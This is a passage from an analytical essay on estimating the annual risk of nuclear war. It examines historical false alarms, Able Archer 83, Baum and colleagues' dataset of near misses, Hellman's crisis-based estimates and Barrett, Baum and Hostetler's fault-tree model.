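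Three more false alarms followed within seven months. Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, described them to Carter in a memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, too short for anyone to act. On 3 June a display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes SAC told its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The false figures then spread to the Pentagon, where a screen at one point showed 220 missiles, all of which had supposedly landed. Officers there called a threat assessment conference, which prompted the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. The conference ended thirty-two minutes after the first false display. The false alarm recurred on 6 June, and SAC's crews started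 their engines again.

A small computer at NORAD had been randomly inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, though Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again.

These alarms look less dangerous than the one in 1979 because the numbers on the displays made no sense as an attack and NORAD's own screens never showed them. Brown wrote that the duty officers had known from the beginning that the warning was probably false. SAC started its bombers' engines anyway, as it did even for doubtful warnings, to keep the planes from being caught on the ground. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he also called the situation "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

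Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials were too confident. The same fault could have coincided with a Soviet missile test, when the radars would have detected a real launch, or with a crisis, when everyone was already afraid. In 1980 it coincided with neither, but either would have removed one of the reasons for disbelieving the warning.

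### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite reported missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that the warning was false. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits him with averting "a panicked retaliation", which is how most people now tell the story.

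Petrov could not launch anything. His job was to assess the warning and pass it on. If he had reported it as real, a launch would still have required his superiors to accept it, then the high command, and then Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader. Baum and colleagues say that Russia is believed to have a process similar to the American series of conferences. The people above Petrov could have asked why the Americans would begin a war with so few missiles, which was one of his own reasons for doubt, and they could have waited to see whether ground radars picked anything up.

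The probability that Petrov's alarm would have escalated is therefore the chance that everyone above him would also have accepted it as real. Suppose three further stages each had a one in five chance of accepting a false warning. The chance that all three would accept it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If each had an even chance, it would be 12.5 per cent. The higher figure is not absurd, because relations with Washington were very bad that month and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Fear of an American attack would have affected every stage, so the stages were not independent checks.

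The evidence for what Petrov did comes largely from his own account years later, though the cause of the alarm is better established. Even simple details vary between accounts. Baum and colleagues describe a single missile and say that Petrov declined to report it, whereas Petrov described one missile followed by four more and said he told his superiors it was a false alarm.

The alarm over a Norwegian rocket on 25 January 1995 supposedly went much further up the chain of command. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights, and EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says it reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometres. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. To them the rocket looked like the kind of submarine-launched missile that might explode high in the atmosphere and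 blind Russian radar before a larger attack.

Baum and colleagues report that Russian nuclear forces went on full alert and that President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase used to authorise a launch. They write that the incident "nearly saw Russia launch nuclear weapons", which is stronger than the evidence allows. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* quotes a former CIA official who called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but adds that officials in Moscow quickly realised their mistake. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, has pointed to some evidence that the alarm did not reach Yeltsin's briefcase that day. If he is right, the false alarm over the rocket was handled at a lower level. Even if the alarm did reach Yeltsin, before ordering a launch he would still have had to conclude, in a year without a crisis between the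 two countries, that the United States had started a nuclear war with one missile.

### Able Archer

In November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an imaginary war. The historian Simon Miles writes in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021) that, in the scenario, fighting that began in Yemen drew in the superpowers, and Soviet forces then took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway.

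Many writers have claimed that Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. Some of the best evidence that it was dangerous comes from the American side. Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, learned that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on alert and chose not to escalate. According to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021), intercepted signals showed that the alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In January 1989, Perroots wrote to senior officials to ask what might have happened if the Americans had begun readying their own forces. His letter led to an official investigation, which concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

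Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise did not cause a Soviet war scare. In the usual story, Project RYaN, a Soviet intelligence programme to look for signs of a coming Western attack, raised the alarm. Miles finds that the programme was nowhere near operational during the exercise in November 1983, and that the Soviet Union and its allies watched the exercise calmly. *Article Review 1024* (Torigian, 2021), a review of Miles, opens with other famous Cold War stories that are probably untrue, such as Khrushchev banging his shoe on a table at the United Nations.

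The two sides are partly talking about different things, since Perroots's evidence concerns what a Soviet air army did and Miles writes mainly about what the people watching the exercise believed. In June 1980 SAC had started its bombers' engines while officers elsewhere were fairly sure that no attack was under way, and Soviet commanders may have taken a similar precaution. If so, Able Archer was a real near miss but a modest one. For it to end in war, the Americans would have had to answer the Soviet alert with one of their own, and Soviet leaders would then have had to decide that an attack was coming.

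A war that began over Able Archer would have been pre-emptive, not inadvertent, yet writers often list the exercise beside the Petrov incident as a false alarm, as Baum and colleagues do. Anyone who tries to count these events has to make many awkward choices like this one.

### Sixty incidents in fourteen scenarios

Baum and colleagues at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute compiled a dataset of 60 incidents from 1945 to January 2018, perhaps the largest of its kind. They drew on ten earlier surveys and other sources, and sorted the incidents by how a nuclear war could have started.

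In the first branch of the scheme, a state uses nuclear weapons first, knowing that nobody has attacked it with them. It may do so during a war it is fighting directly, a proxy war it supports, or a crisis without fighting. Each can escalate intentionally or unintentionally, which makes six scenarios.

The second branch covers states that wrongly believe another state has attacked them with nuclear weapons. In some scenarios a bomb has exploded, but not as an act of war. It may be a state's own weapon in the wrong hands, a bomb built by terrorists, or an accident at home or abroad. In the others there is no explosion, and the false alarm comes from a military exercise, some other event such as a research rocket, human error or faulty equipment. These eight scenarios bring the total to fourteen.

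| How a war might have begun | Scenarios | Incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended escalation of a war or crisis | 3 | 29 | Berlin 1961, Kargil 1999 |
| Unintended escalation of a war or crisis | 3 | 5 | Submarine B-59 |
| Nuclear explosion outside a war | 4 | 11 | Bomber crash at Goldsboro, 1961 |
| False alarm | 4 | 15 | Petrov, the Norwegian rocket |

One of the 60 incidents is the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far. The other 59 vary widely in seriousness. In the Goldsboro accident, a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs, and five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. At the other extreme, the list includes an attempt by the Islamic State to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. It also includes an ultimatum that President Truman claimed to have sent to Stalin in 1946, although a researcher found no evidence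 that he had. Nearly half of the incidents are wars and crises in which leaders made nuclear threats or discussed using nuclear weapons, often without taking much further action.

The Cuban crisis alone accounts for six entries. The first two are the crisis itself and B-59. The third is a disputed story of a mistaken launch order on Okinawa, and the fourth is a satellite that radar operators mistook for a missile heading for Florida. In the fifth, a guard raised the alarm about an intruder, which turned out to be a bear, and the alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, sending nuclear-armed aircraft towards the runway. The sixth is a false warning through a spy's secret signal just after the crisis. So a tenth of the dataset comes from less than three weeks. It would be a mistake to treat the six as independent events spread over the decades, because the others made each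 one more likely and more dangerous. Neither of the U-2 incidents has an entry, though both were at least as serious as the bear incident.

The dataset lists the Cuban incidents separately but has a single entry for the 1980 chip failure, although Brown told Carter about three alarms. Grouping the Cuban incidents and counting each 1980 alarm would be just as reasonable, and would change the total.

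Some of the sorting is doubtful too. Baum and colleagues found no incidents that could have led to an accidental explosion on foreign soil, but they classed the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed American bomber at Thule as an accident at home, although Thule is in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. They also leave out a well-known accident in 1966, when four hydrogen bombs fell from an American bomber at Palomares in Spain. They acknowledge that they did not attempt a complete list, that some incidents fit more than one scenario, and that they probably found a larger share of the conventional wars than of the terrorist plots.

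### What secrecy hides

Secrecy is a more serious problem than the sorting. Ten of the fifteen false alarms misled Americans, four misled the Soviet Union or Russia, and one sent a French bomber into the air. None comes from Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, though at least one of these states has probably had a false alarm. Baum and colleagues expect their list to overrepresent American incidents because the United States is relatively open and researchers have studied it well.

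Even the American record has gaps. The 60 incidents leave out an alarm on 3 October 1979, five weeks before the one that woke Brzezinski, although it led to a threat assessment conference. At four that morning, the Pentagon telephoned Odom about a missile from a submarine off the coast of Oregon. Odom's memorandum from the same day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), says that a radar had reported the launch with high confidence. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the radar had detected an object in space, not a missile. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, the Archive reports.

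The dataset includes a similar alarm from March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched missiles near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise and the projected path of one included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. A declassified note from the National Security Archive shows that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when both missiles that officers were tracking turned out to be landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. The two incidents are about equally serious, but only the Kuril Islands alarm is in the dataset, mainly because of when researchers learned about each one.

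Officials had reasons to keep near misses quiet. Brown told Carter that the government should be "brutally honest internally" about the 1980 alarms but fix them with as little publicity as possible. The commanders of the Soviet submarines left the B-59 incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962, and the National Security Archive says they tried to suppress the story for almost forty years. After the November 1979 alarm, a senior State Department adviser wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence". Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's model of war by false alarm uses yearly counts of such warnings, which are far higher than the number of incidents in a list of famous ones.

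Secrecy hides some near misses, which lowers estimates of the annual risk. Exaggeration raises those estimates by making known incidents look closer to war than they were, as probably happened when the stories of B-59 and the Norwegian rocket were retold. There is no reason to think that the two errors cancel out.

### Where to draw the line

Baum and colleagues do not say how close any of the 60 incidents came to nuclear war, which they regard as a matter of historical interpretation. They cite two studies that reached opposite conclusions. In a 2014 report, Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued that many incidents came quite close. Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst, argued in 2017 that no incident since 1945 had come close. Chatham House has also used Petrov, Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket as its three case studies of near nuclear use.

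One way to think about how close an incident came is to compare a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons with the threshold that inclination must cross before the state acts. The inclination rises in a crisis or after a false warning. The threshold may be lower under an aggressive leader and higher where the taboo against nuclear weapons is strong. An incident is close if it brings the inclination near the threshold. On the more dramatic account of B-59, Savitsky's inclination crossed his threshold but Arkhipov's did not, so the submarine did not fire. But nobody can observe the inclination or the threshold, and the witnesses disagree about whether even Savitsky's inclination crossed his threshold.

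People therefore use cruder signs of closeness, and these give different rankings. Goldsboro was among the worst incidents by the number of safety devices that failed, but the explosion that nearly happened would have been in North Carolina. It could have started a war only if American leaders had also blamed the Soviet Union for it. The November 1979 alarm was terrifying when judged by the time remaining, though radars and satellites had already contradicted it. Another sign is whether anyone prepared nuclear forces for use. This happened after the 1980 chip failure but not after Petrov's alarm, because he stopped the warning before anyone could act on it.

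The number of near misses depends heavily on what counts as one. The dataset covers about seventy-two years after 1945 and lists 59 incidents other than the Second World War, or one about every fifteen months. Its fifteen false alarms average about one every five years. In six of those fifteen, the entries describe nuclear forces getting ready or taking off, which is one every twelve years. Only the Norwegian rocket set off an alarm about incoming missiles that reportedly reached a head of state, and Podvig doubts even that.

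A low threshold for counting near misses need not inflate the estimated risk, as long as the escalation probability applies to the same set of events. If one in a hundred false alarms like the fifteen on the list would lead to war, the annual risk is 15/72 × 1/100, or about 0.2 per cent. If all of the danger lies in the six alarms that moved nuclear forces, the escalation probability for those six must be one in forty to give the same annual risk, since 6/72 × 1/40 is also about 0.2 per cent. Someone who counted all fifteen alarms but treated each as being as serious as the worst six would multiply 15/72 by 1/40 and get 0.5 per cent, two and a half times the consistent estimate. This mistake is easy to make because long lists make danger seem frequent, while vivid cases shape people's sense of how dangerous each alarm was.

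A strict definition of a near miss keeps the incidents that reveal most about how a war might start, but it leaves too few of them to show how often they happen. If the rate is constant, fifteen events in seventy-two years give a standard 95 per cent interval for the true frequency of about one every nine years to one every three. A single event in the same period gives an interval of about one every 2,800 years to one every thirteen.

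## Hellman's estimate from the frequency of crises

Martin Hellman bases his estimate on a very strict definition of a near miss, under which the Cuban missile crisis is the only clear example. He compares each year to a coin toss, which shows why one example may still be strong evidence. If the coin had dropped flat on tails every time, Hellman writes, that would be extra evidence for Schlesinger's view that deterrence can last. A toss that teeters on its edge first is evidence for McNamara's view that it cannot. The 1962 crisis should therefore raise an estimate of the risk, and the many quiet years should lower it.

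It is harder to turn near misses into a probability, as Hellman's other example, Concorde, shows. The fleet had fifty-seven tyre failures before the crash of July 2000, an average of one per 1,500 flights, which implies about 85,500 flights without a crash. An analyst at the time might have known that six of the failures had pierced a fuel tank, but not how often a pierced tank brings down an aircraft. Since none of the six had done so, the rule of succession would give a chance of 1/(6 + 2), or one in eight, that the next one would. Multiplying that by the rate of six pierced tanks in 85,500 flights gives about 9 crashes per million flights. If the analyst had ignored the tyres and applied the rule to the flights alone, the estimate would have been 1/(85,500 + 2), or about 12 per million. After the crash, Concorde's actual rate was 11.64 per million, compared with 1.25 or less for the various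 versions of the Boeing 737.

The analyst could have learned from the tyre failures what to fix, but they hardly change the estimate, because it depends so much on the unknown chance that a pierced tank leads to a crash. A better estimate needs other evidence, such as the fuel fires on other aircraft that Hellman suggests. For nuclear war, the unknown is the chance that a crisis leads to a first nuclear explosion. Hellman estimates it mainly from the opinions of people who took part in the deliberations in 1962.

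### Three events in fifty years

Hellman published his first estimate in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), an article for engineers. He wrote that nobody had analysed the risk of nuclear deterrence in this way before. A full analysis would add up the risks from every accident chain that could end in nuclear war. Hellman was working alone and chose only one chain, a crisis over Cuba. In his Stanford University handout, he divides this chain into four steps: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war.

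He found three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have started a Cuban crisis. The United States began placing nuclear missiles in Turkey in 1961, which contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put Soviet missiles in Cuba. In the 1980s President Reagan threatened a new naval blockade of Cuba to stop arms that he believed were reaching left-wing rebels in El Salvador. Lifting the old blockade had been part of the deal that ended the 1962 crisis, so Hellman thinks Moscow might have threatened to bring its missiles back. The most recent event was the American plan for a missile defence system in eastern Europe, to which Russia objected.

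Hellman counted three events in fifty years that could have led to a major crisis, a rate of 6 per cent a year. One of the three did, so he put the chance that such an event leads to a major crisis at one in three. Multiplying the two gives a rate of 2 per cent a year for crises like the Cuban missile crisis, or an average of one every fifty years.

It is doubtful whether the three events belong together. The United States put missiles in Turkey, whereas Reagan only threatened a blockade. Missile defence in Europe could cause a crisis over Cuba only if Russia chose to respond in Cuba, as Khrushchev had. The list also leaves out the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, although, according to Hellman's later chapter, it contributed to Castro's decision to accept Soviet nuclear weapons.

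None of this affects the result, however, because the number of events cancels out. The rate of crises is 3/50 × 1/3, or 1/50. Had Hellman found ten such events, he would have multiplied 20 per cent a year by one in ten and still reached 2 per cent. Reagan's threat and the dispute over missile defence, which might have led to crises, therefore add nothing to the estimate, which depends only on there having been one crisis in fifty years. Hellman later merged the two steps into a single rate of major crises, because fewer numbers leave less room for error or unconscious bias.

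Hellman accepts that 1 per cent or 4 per cent a year could also be defended, but a single event in fifty years is compatible with a much wider range. The standard 95 per cent interval runs from one crisis in about 2,000 years to one in nine years.

### The odds in October 1962

Hellman could not count past cases to estimate the chance that a crisis like the one in 1962 leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. He instead used what he calls a crude form of expert elicitation, in which an analyst combines the opinions of experts who disagree. His experts were four of the Americans who managed the 1962 crisis.

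Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. Hellman adds that Kennedy told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone, which suggests he meant it. McNamara gave no number, but he remembered walking to his car one evening and fearing he might never see another Saturday night. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at about one in 100. Douglas Dillon, another adviser, said at a conference in 1987 that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange".

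These opinions range from almost nothing to 50 per cent. Hellman used 10 to 50 per cent and discounted the two optimists because they had not known about the nuclear torpedoes on the Soviet submarines or the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. This is a good objection to Dillon, who said in the same remarks that he and others had thought they might have to invade. American troops would then have landed among nuclear weapons he did not know about.

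The objection works less well against Bundy. Kennedy had not known about those weapons either, yet his odds were at least thirty times higher than Bundy's. The two men had seen much the same intelligence, so they must have disagreed about something else, perhaps how readily the leaders on each side would back down. One reason to take Kennedy's figure seriously is that he knew his own intentions better than Bundy did. But the figure comes from Sorensen's account, and Kennedy, having just come through the crisis, might have wanted people to think it had been very dangerous. Hellman (2022) himself warns in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* that participants sometimes had reasons to exaggerate the risk and sometimes to play it down.

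Historians have since found some reassuring evidence. Hellman's Stanford University handout quotes Fursenko and Naftali, who worked from Soviet documents and found a draft order that would have let the commander in Cuba use his battlefield nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded and he lost contact with Moscow. The order needed two signatures, and the defence minister never signed it. Hellman answers that the commander could almost certainly have used the weapons without permission, since the weapons probably had no locks to prevent it. He is probably right, but the unsigned order still shows that Moscow was trying to keep control.

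Hellman estimates the chance that the officers of the submarine B-59 would have agreed to fire its nuclear torpedo. In the account he uses, one of two officers wanted to fire and the other did not. He gives each an even chance of wanting to, so the chance that both would agree is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. In other accounts three officers took part and two were in favour, which gives (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. Adding an officer who can refuse should make a launch less likely, but the estimate rises because all the probabilities come from a few votes on one night. Hellman says that the rule requiring everyone to agree needs careful examination. The calculation also treats the officers' decisions as independent and relies on the more dramatic story of B-59, which is far from certain to be true.

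By 2022 Hellman put the chance that a crisis like Cuba's would end in full-scale nuclear war at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that the submarine incident alone justified this estimate. If the chance of a launch was 25 per cent, the incident alone justifies it only if one torpedo fired at an American ship had at least a 40 per cent chance of leading to full-scale war. Kennedy had just held back after a Soviet missile killed an American pilot, so he might also have held back after a torpedo attack.

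### The 2008 range

The whole calculation from 2008 looks like this:

| Step | Estimate | Annual probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a Cuban crisis | 3 in 50 years | 6% |
| The event leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | 0.2–1% |
| Nuclear use grows into full-scale war | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% |

Hellman gave the last range in a summary of the paper that year. The 10 to 50 per cent probability of escalation to full-scale war follows from it, because 0.2 × 0.1 is 0.02 and 1 × 0.5 is 0.5.

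In a later chapter, Hellman writes that his 2008 paper put the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use at 1 to 50 per cent, which appears to be a slip. His handout gives 10 to 50 per cent, and so does Blackman (2009), *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think*, a Stanford news report from the time. The arithmetic also fits 10 to 50 per cent. If the range had started at 1 per cent, the risk of nuclear use would already have been as low as 0.02 per cent a year. To end with a range of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent for full-scale war, Hellman would have had to assume that nuclear use was certain to become full-scale war at the low end and had only an even chance of doing so at the high end. He probably confused the 10 to 50 per cent with the 1 to 50 per cent that he drew from the participants' statements before discounting Bundy and Dillon.

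Hellman called his result a lower bound because it left out every war that did not begin over Cuba. He did leave out lesser crises and false alarms elsewhere, which could add to the risk, but it is less clear that he left out any major crises. His later work counts only one major crisis worldwide in sixty-six years, or 1.5 per cent a year, which is lower than the 2 per cent he had given for Cuba alone. That one crisis was over Cuba, so his original analysis already included it. If Bundy's odds were closer to the truth than Kennedy's, the real risk could be below Hellman's range even with the other causes added.

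Blackman reports Hellman's view that a child born in 2009 had at least a 10 per cent chance of dying early because of nuclear war. This figure calls for the same caution, since Hellman's published range gives about 1.5 to 32 per cent over a life of seventy-eight years.

### How Hellman reached 1 per cent a year

By 2020 Hellman preferred a simpler argument. He credits James Scouras with persuading him that an estimate to the nearest power of ten was more appropriate for now, and with warning that analysts would have to do a fuller study very carefully to keep biases from affecting the conclusion. *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), a pair of essays in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives the argument at greater length.

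Hellman first rules out a risk of 10 per cent a year, because the world would have needed extraordinary luck to survive six decades at that rate. He then rules out 0.1 per cent, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before nuclear war became likely. That leaves 1 per cent as the nearest power of ten, which he takes to cover about 0.3 to 3 per cent. William Perry, a former secretary of defence with a doctorate in mathematics, told Hellman that he agreed. So did most of the roughly 1,000 people whom Hellman polled informally over ten years. Their agreement is weak evidence, since few people can intuitively distinguish 0.1 from 0.3 per cent a year.

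The calculations from the clean record showed that the upper limit is sound. The lower limit depends on how often crises happen and how they end. One major crisis in sixty-six years would mean about fifteen in 1,000 years, and Hellman thinks at least one of the fifteen would probably lead to nuclear war. In the exchange with Cerf he expects about ten such crises in 1,000 years, and in 2022 he expects between ten and twenty.

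Let q be the escalation probability of a major crisis. If it is the same for each crisis, the chance that at least one of fifteen ends in nuclear war is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁵.

| Escalation probability | Chance of war in fifteen crises | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy) | 14% | 0.015% |
| 10% (Hellman's minimum) | 79% | 0.15% |
| 33% (Kennedy's lower figure) | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% (Kennedy's higher figure) | over 99.9% | 0.8% |

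If each crisis has a 10 per cent chance of escalating to nuclear war, Hellman is right that humanity would probably not get through fifteen of them without one, but at Bundy's estimate of 1 per cent it probably would. The chance of war over fifteen crises passes one half when the escalation probability is about 4.5 per cent. Anyone who rejects Bundy's estimate can accept Hellman's claim about the fifteen crises, but that claim doesn't establish the limit Hellman wants.

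An annual risk of 0.1 per cent already implies a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war within 1,000 years, so someone who accepts that rate also thinks a war will probably happen by then. Raising the chance from 63 to 79 per cent raises the annual risk only from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent, which is still well below the bottom of Hellman's range. To rule out every value that rounds to 0.1 per cent, he would have to show that the risk is above 0.3 per cent, which requires an escalation probability of about 20 per cent. For major crises alone to produce a risk of 1 per cent a year, about two in three would have to end in nuclear war, which is higher than even Kennedy's estimate of the odds.

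Lesser crises seem unlikely to make up the difference. In the *Bulletin*, Hellman expects about 100 of them in 1,000 years, comparable to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 or the war in Georgia in 2008. An annual risk of 1 per cent implies an average of ten nuclear wars in that time, if the world could start again after each one. Ten major crises at Kennedy's lower odds would lead to a little over three. To account for the rest, about one in fifteen of the lesser crises would have to end in nuclear war. That seems too high for events like the Georgian war, given that Bundy put the odds for Cuba at one in 100 and Hellman says that no other event of the Cold War was as dangerous as Cuba.

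His method therefore fits an annual risk of a few tenths of a per cent better than one of 1 per cent. Someone who gave equal weight to Bundy's 1 per cent and Kennedy's one in three would have an average escalation probability of 17 per cent. The annual risk from major crises would then be about 0.26 per cent, which gives a one in five chance of war over eighty-five years. Because the average is about half of Kennedy's figure and seventeen times Bundy's, anyone who gives Kennedy's estimate even half the weight should still be worried.

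Most of the evidence behind the later estimate also concerns a different event from the one being estimated. In 2008 Hellman treated full-scale war as a separate step after the first use of a nuclear weapon. In the newer argument he estimates the risk of "a nuclear war" directly from crises, then uses the result as the risk of a full-scale one. If first use leads to full-scale war only 10 to 50 per cent of the time, as he assumed in 2008, leaving out that step makes the estimate two to ten times too high.

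Hellman applies his estimate of 1 per cent a year only to the period before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. He compares that risk to playing Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver once every fifteen years. He thought that during the war in Ukraine the world was playing about once a year, a risk of about 17 per cent. The chance of surviving four such years is 48 per cent, so the absence of nuclear use since the invasion is only weak evidence against this figure. But he gives no calculation for it. If the invasion counts as a second major crisis, there have been two in the seventy-one years since 1955. With an escalation probability of 10 per cent, the long-run risk is then about 0.28 per cent a year, still below 1 per cent.

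### Cerf's objection and other replies

Vinton Cerf, who helped invent the internet's basic protocols and is an old friend of Hellman's, agrees with him that nuclear deterrence cannot last. In their exchange, Cerf argues that numbers are the wrong way to persuade people, because many find mathematics confusing and others can twist an estimate to support what they already believe. He prefers an image that Hellman invented, in which a man wearing a vest full of explosives sits down beside you. The man explains that he is not a suicide bomber, because the two buttons that set off the vest are in Washington and Moscow, but you would still get away from him as fast as you could.

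Cerf has a point about the numbers, because an analyst who starts from Kennedy's lower odds gets an annual risk about thirty times higher than one who starts from Bundy's, and nothing in the calculation shows which to choose. But writing the numbers down makes it clear that the two analysts disagree about very little besides the escalation probability. Cerf also holds that any risk of a global nuclear war is unacceptable. That does not help in choosing between policies that all carry some risk, and defenders of deterrence believe that disarmament carries a good deal. Hellman replied in 2022 that most people do respond better to the qualitative case, but that without numbers opponents can dismiss it as mere opinion.

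Engineers judged the method more favorably. *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, asked J. Wesley Hines, a professor of nuclear engineering, to look at the 2008 calculation. According to an extract a reader posted on Slashdot, Hines found the argument rational and the methods justified, though he said people could dispute the numbers. Robert Charette, a risk consultant, agreed but thought Hellman should also have asked what would happen without nuclear weapons.

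A more direct challenge is that the rate of crises may have fallen. Scouras writes in *Framing the Questions* that the risk of nuclear war with Russia has "clearly receded" since the Cold War because the two sides are much less hostile. If so, a crisis from 1962 is weak evidence of how often to expect one now, and Hellman's constant rate is too high. Hellman answers with a list of dangerous events since 1990, including the 1999 confrontation at Pristina airport in Kosovo, where a British general refused an American general's order and told him, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you." The list supports Hellman's view that the danger did not end with the Cold War, but it includes no crisis before 2022 comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, so it does not show that major crises were as likely as before.

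In *How risky is nuclear optimism?*, Hellman (2011) proposed that Congress ask the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, for a proper risk analysis of deterrence. Congress later ordered a study of whether such methods are suitable, and Hellman wrote his 2020 comments for it. He has since suggested that analysts might focus on how often major crises occur and how to prevent them, which would avoid arguments about events that have never happened. Halving the number of crises would halve the risk they pose, whether Kennedy or Bundy was right about the odds.

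## Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's model of war by false alarm

Hellman estimates the risk from crises, which leaves out a war that begins in a calm period because a warning system falsely reports an attack. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimate the risk of war by false alarm between the United States and Russia, both in calm periods and in crises. Their average estimate is about 2 per cent a year, twice Hellman's figure for nuclear war from all causes. Much of it comes from how they treat steps that have no known failures.

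### How a warning reaches the president

The model follows the three kinds of conference that NORAD used in 1979 and 1980. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a master's thesis, explains what moves a warning from one conference to the next. When a satellite detects the heat of a burning rocket motor, duty officers hold a missile display conference. If a ground radar then picks up the missile, the commander of NORAD calls a threat assessment conference and states high or low confidence that the attack is real. Only high confidence leads to a missile attack conference with the president. "No missile attack conference has ever been called," Marsh wrote, and Barrett and colleagues knew of none in the United States as of 2013.

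Requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack guards against natural events that can fool one of them, such as sunlight on clouds. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a later paper for the American research organisation RAND, Barrett (2016) points out that this requirement does not help against faults outside the sensors, such as the chip that failed in 1980.

There may be very little time to check a warning. Marsh estimates that a land-based missile would take 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine near the coast 9 to 12. After subtracting the time for detection, assessment and carrying out a launch order, she finds that a president would have 14 to 21 minutes to decide about land-based missiles. For submarine missiles he would have three minutes at most, and possibly none.

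A country can gain time by accepting weaker evidence. Leaders following a policy of launch under attack wait until both satellites and radars report missiles, while launch on warning requires only one kind of sensor. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries use the stricter policy in calm periods and the looser one in a crisis. They cite the nuclear specialist Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two of these justified high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence would already point towards war, so a false alarm from a single sensor could be enough to justify high confidence in an attack.

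### Models from the 1980s

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 led several researchers to model accidental war. In Bernard Bereanu's model, an American alarm automatically triggers an American launch, which sets off the Soviet warning system and then a Soviet launch. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if officers could not resolve an alarm in time. Marsh criticised both models for leaving out people, because officers judge the data at every stage. She also objected that the launch system is separate from the warning system. She concluded that accidental war was not very probable under launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

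Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's figures on false alarms to study a long crisis in which both sides would launch on warning. They found about a 50 per cent chance that such a crisis would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack, but they did not estimate how often crises happen. Barrett and colleagues do, and they also include false alarms in calm periods and the chance that a leader decides not to launch.

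### The fault tree

They join these events in a fault tree, a diagram that uses AND and OR to compute the probability of a failure. Engineers use such diagrams for nuclear power plants. In what follows, a low-level alarm is one that leads to a missile display conference, and a serious alarm is one that leads to a threat assessment conference. In words, the tree looks like this:

- Inadvertent nuclear war happens if a country launches by mistake in a calm period OR during a crisis.
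- A launch in a calm period requires a serious false alarm AND its promotion to a missile attack conference AND a leader's decision to launch.
- A launch during a crisis requires a crisis AND a false alarm AND promotion AND a decision to launch. Here the false alarm may be a serious one OR an unresolved low-level one.
- An unresolved low-level alarm requires a low-level alarm AND a delay in explaining it that outlasts the time leaders have to decide.
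- A serious false alarm comes from the usual causes, such as faulty equipment, OR from a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like a missile attack.

In the model, low-level alarms matter only in a crisis because that is when, according to Blair, NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. NORAD feared that an enemy might sabotage its sensors before attacking. Barrett and colleagues treat an alarm that nobody can explain in time as equivalent to the unexplained loss of a sensor.

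Each kind of alarm has a rate, the average number per year. An AND multiplies that rate by the probability of each further condition, and an OR adds the rates of the separate paths. Barrett and colleagues write the total as

x = Σᵢ xᵢ Πⱼ pᵢⱼ,

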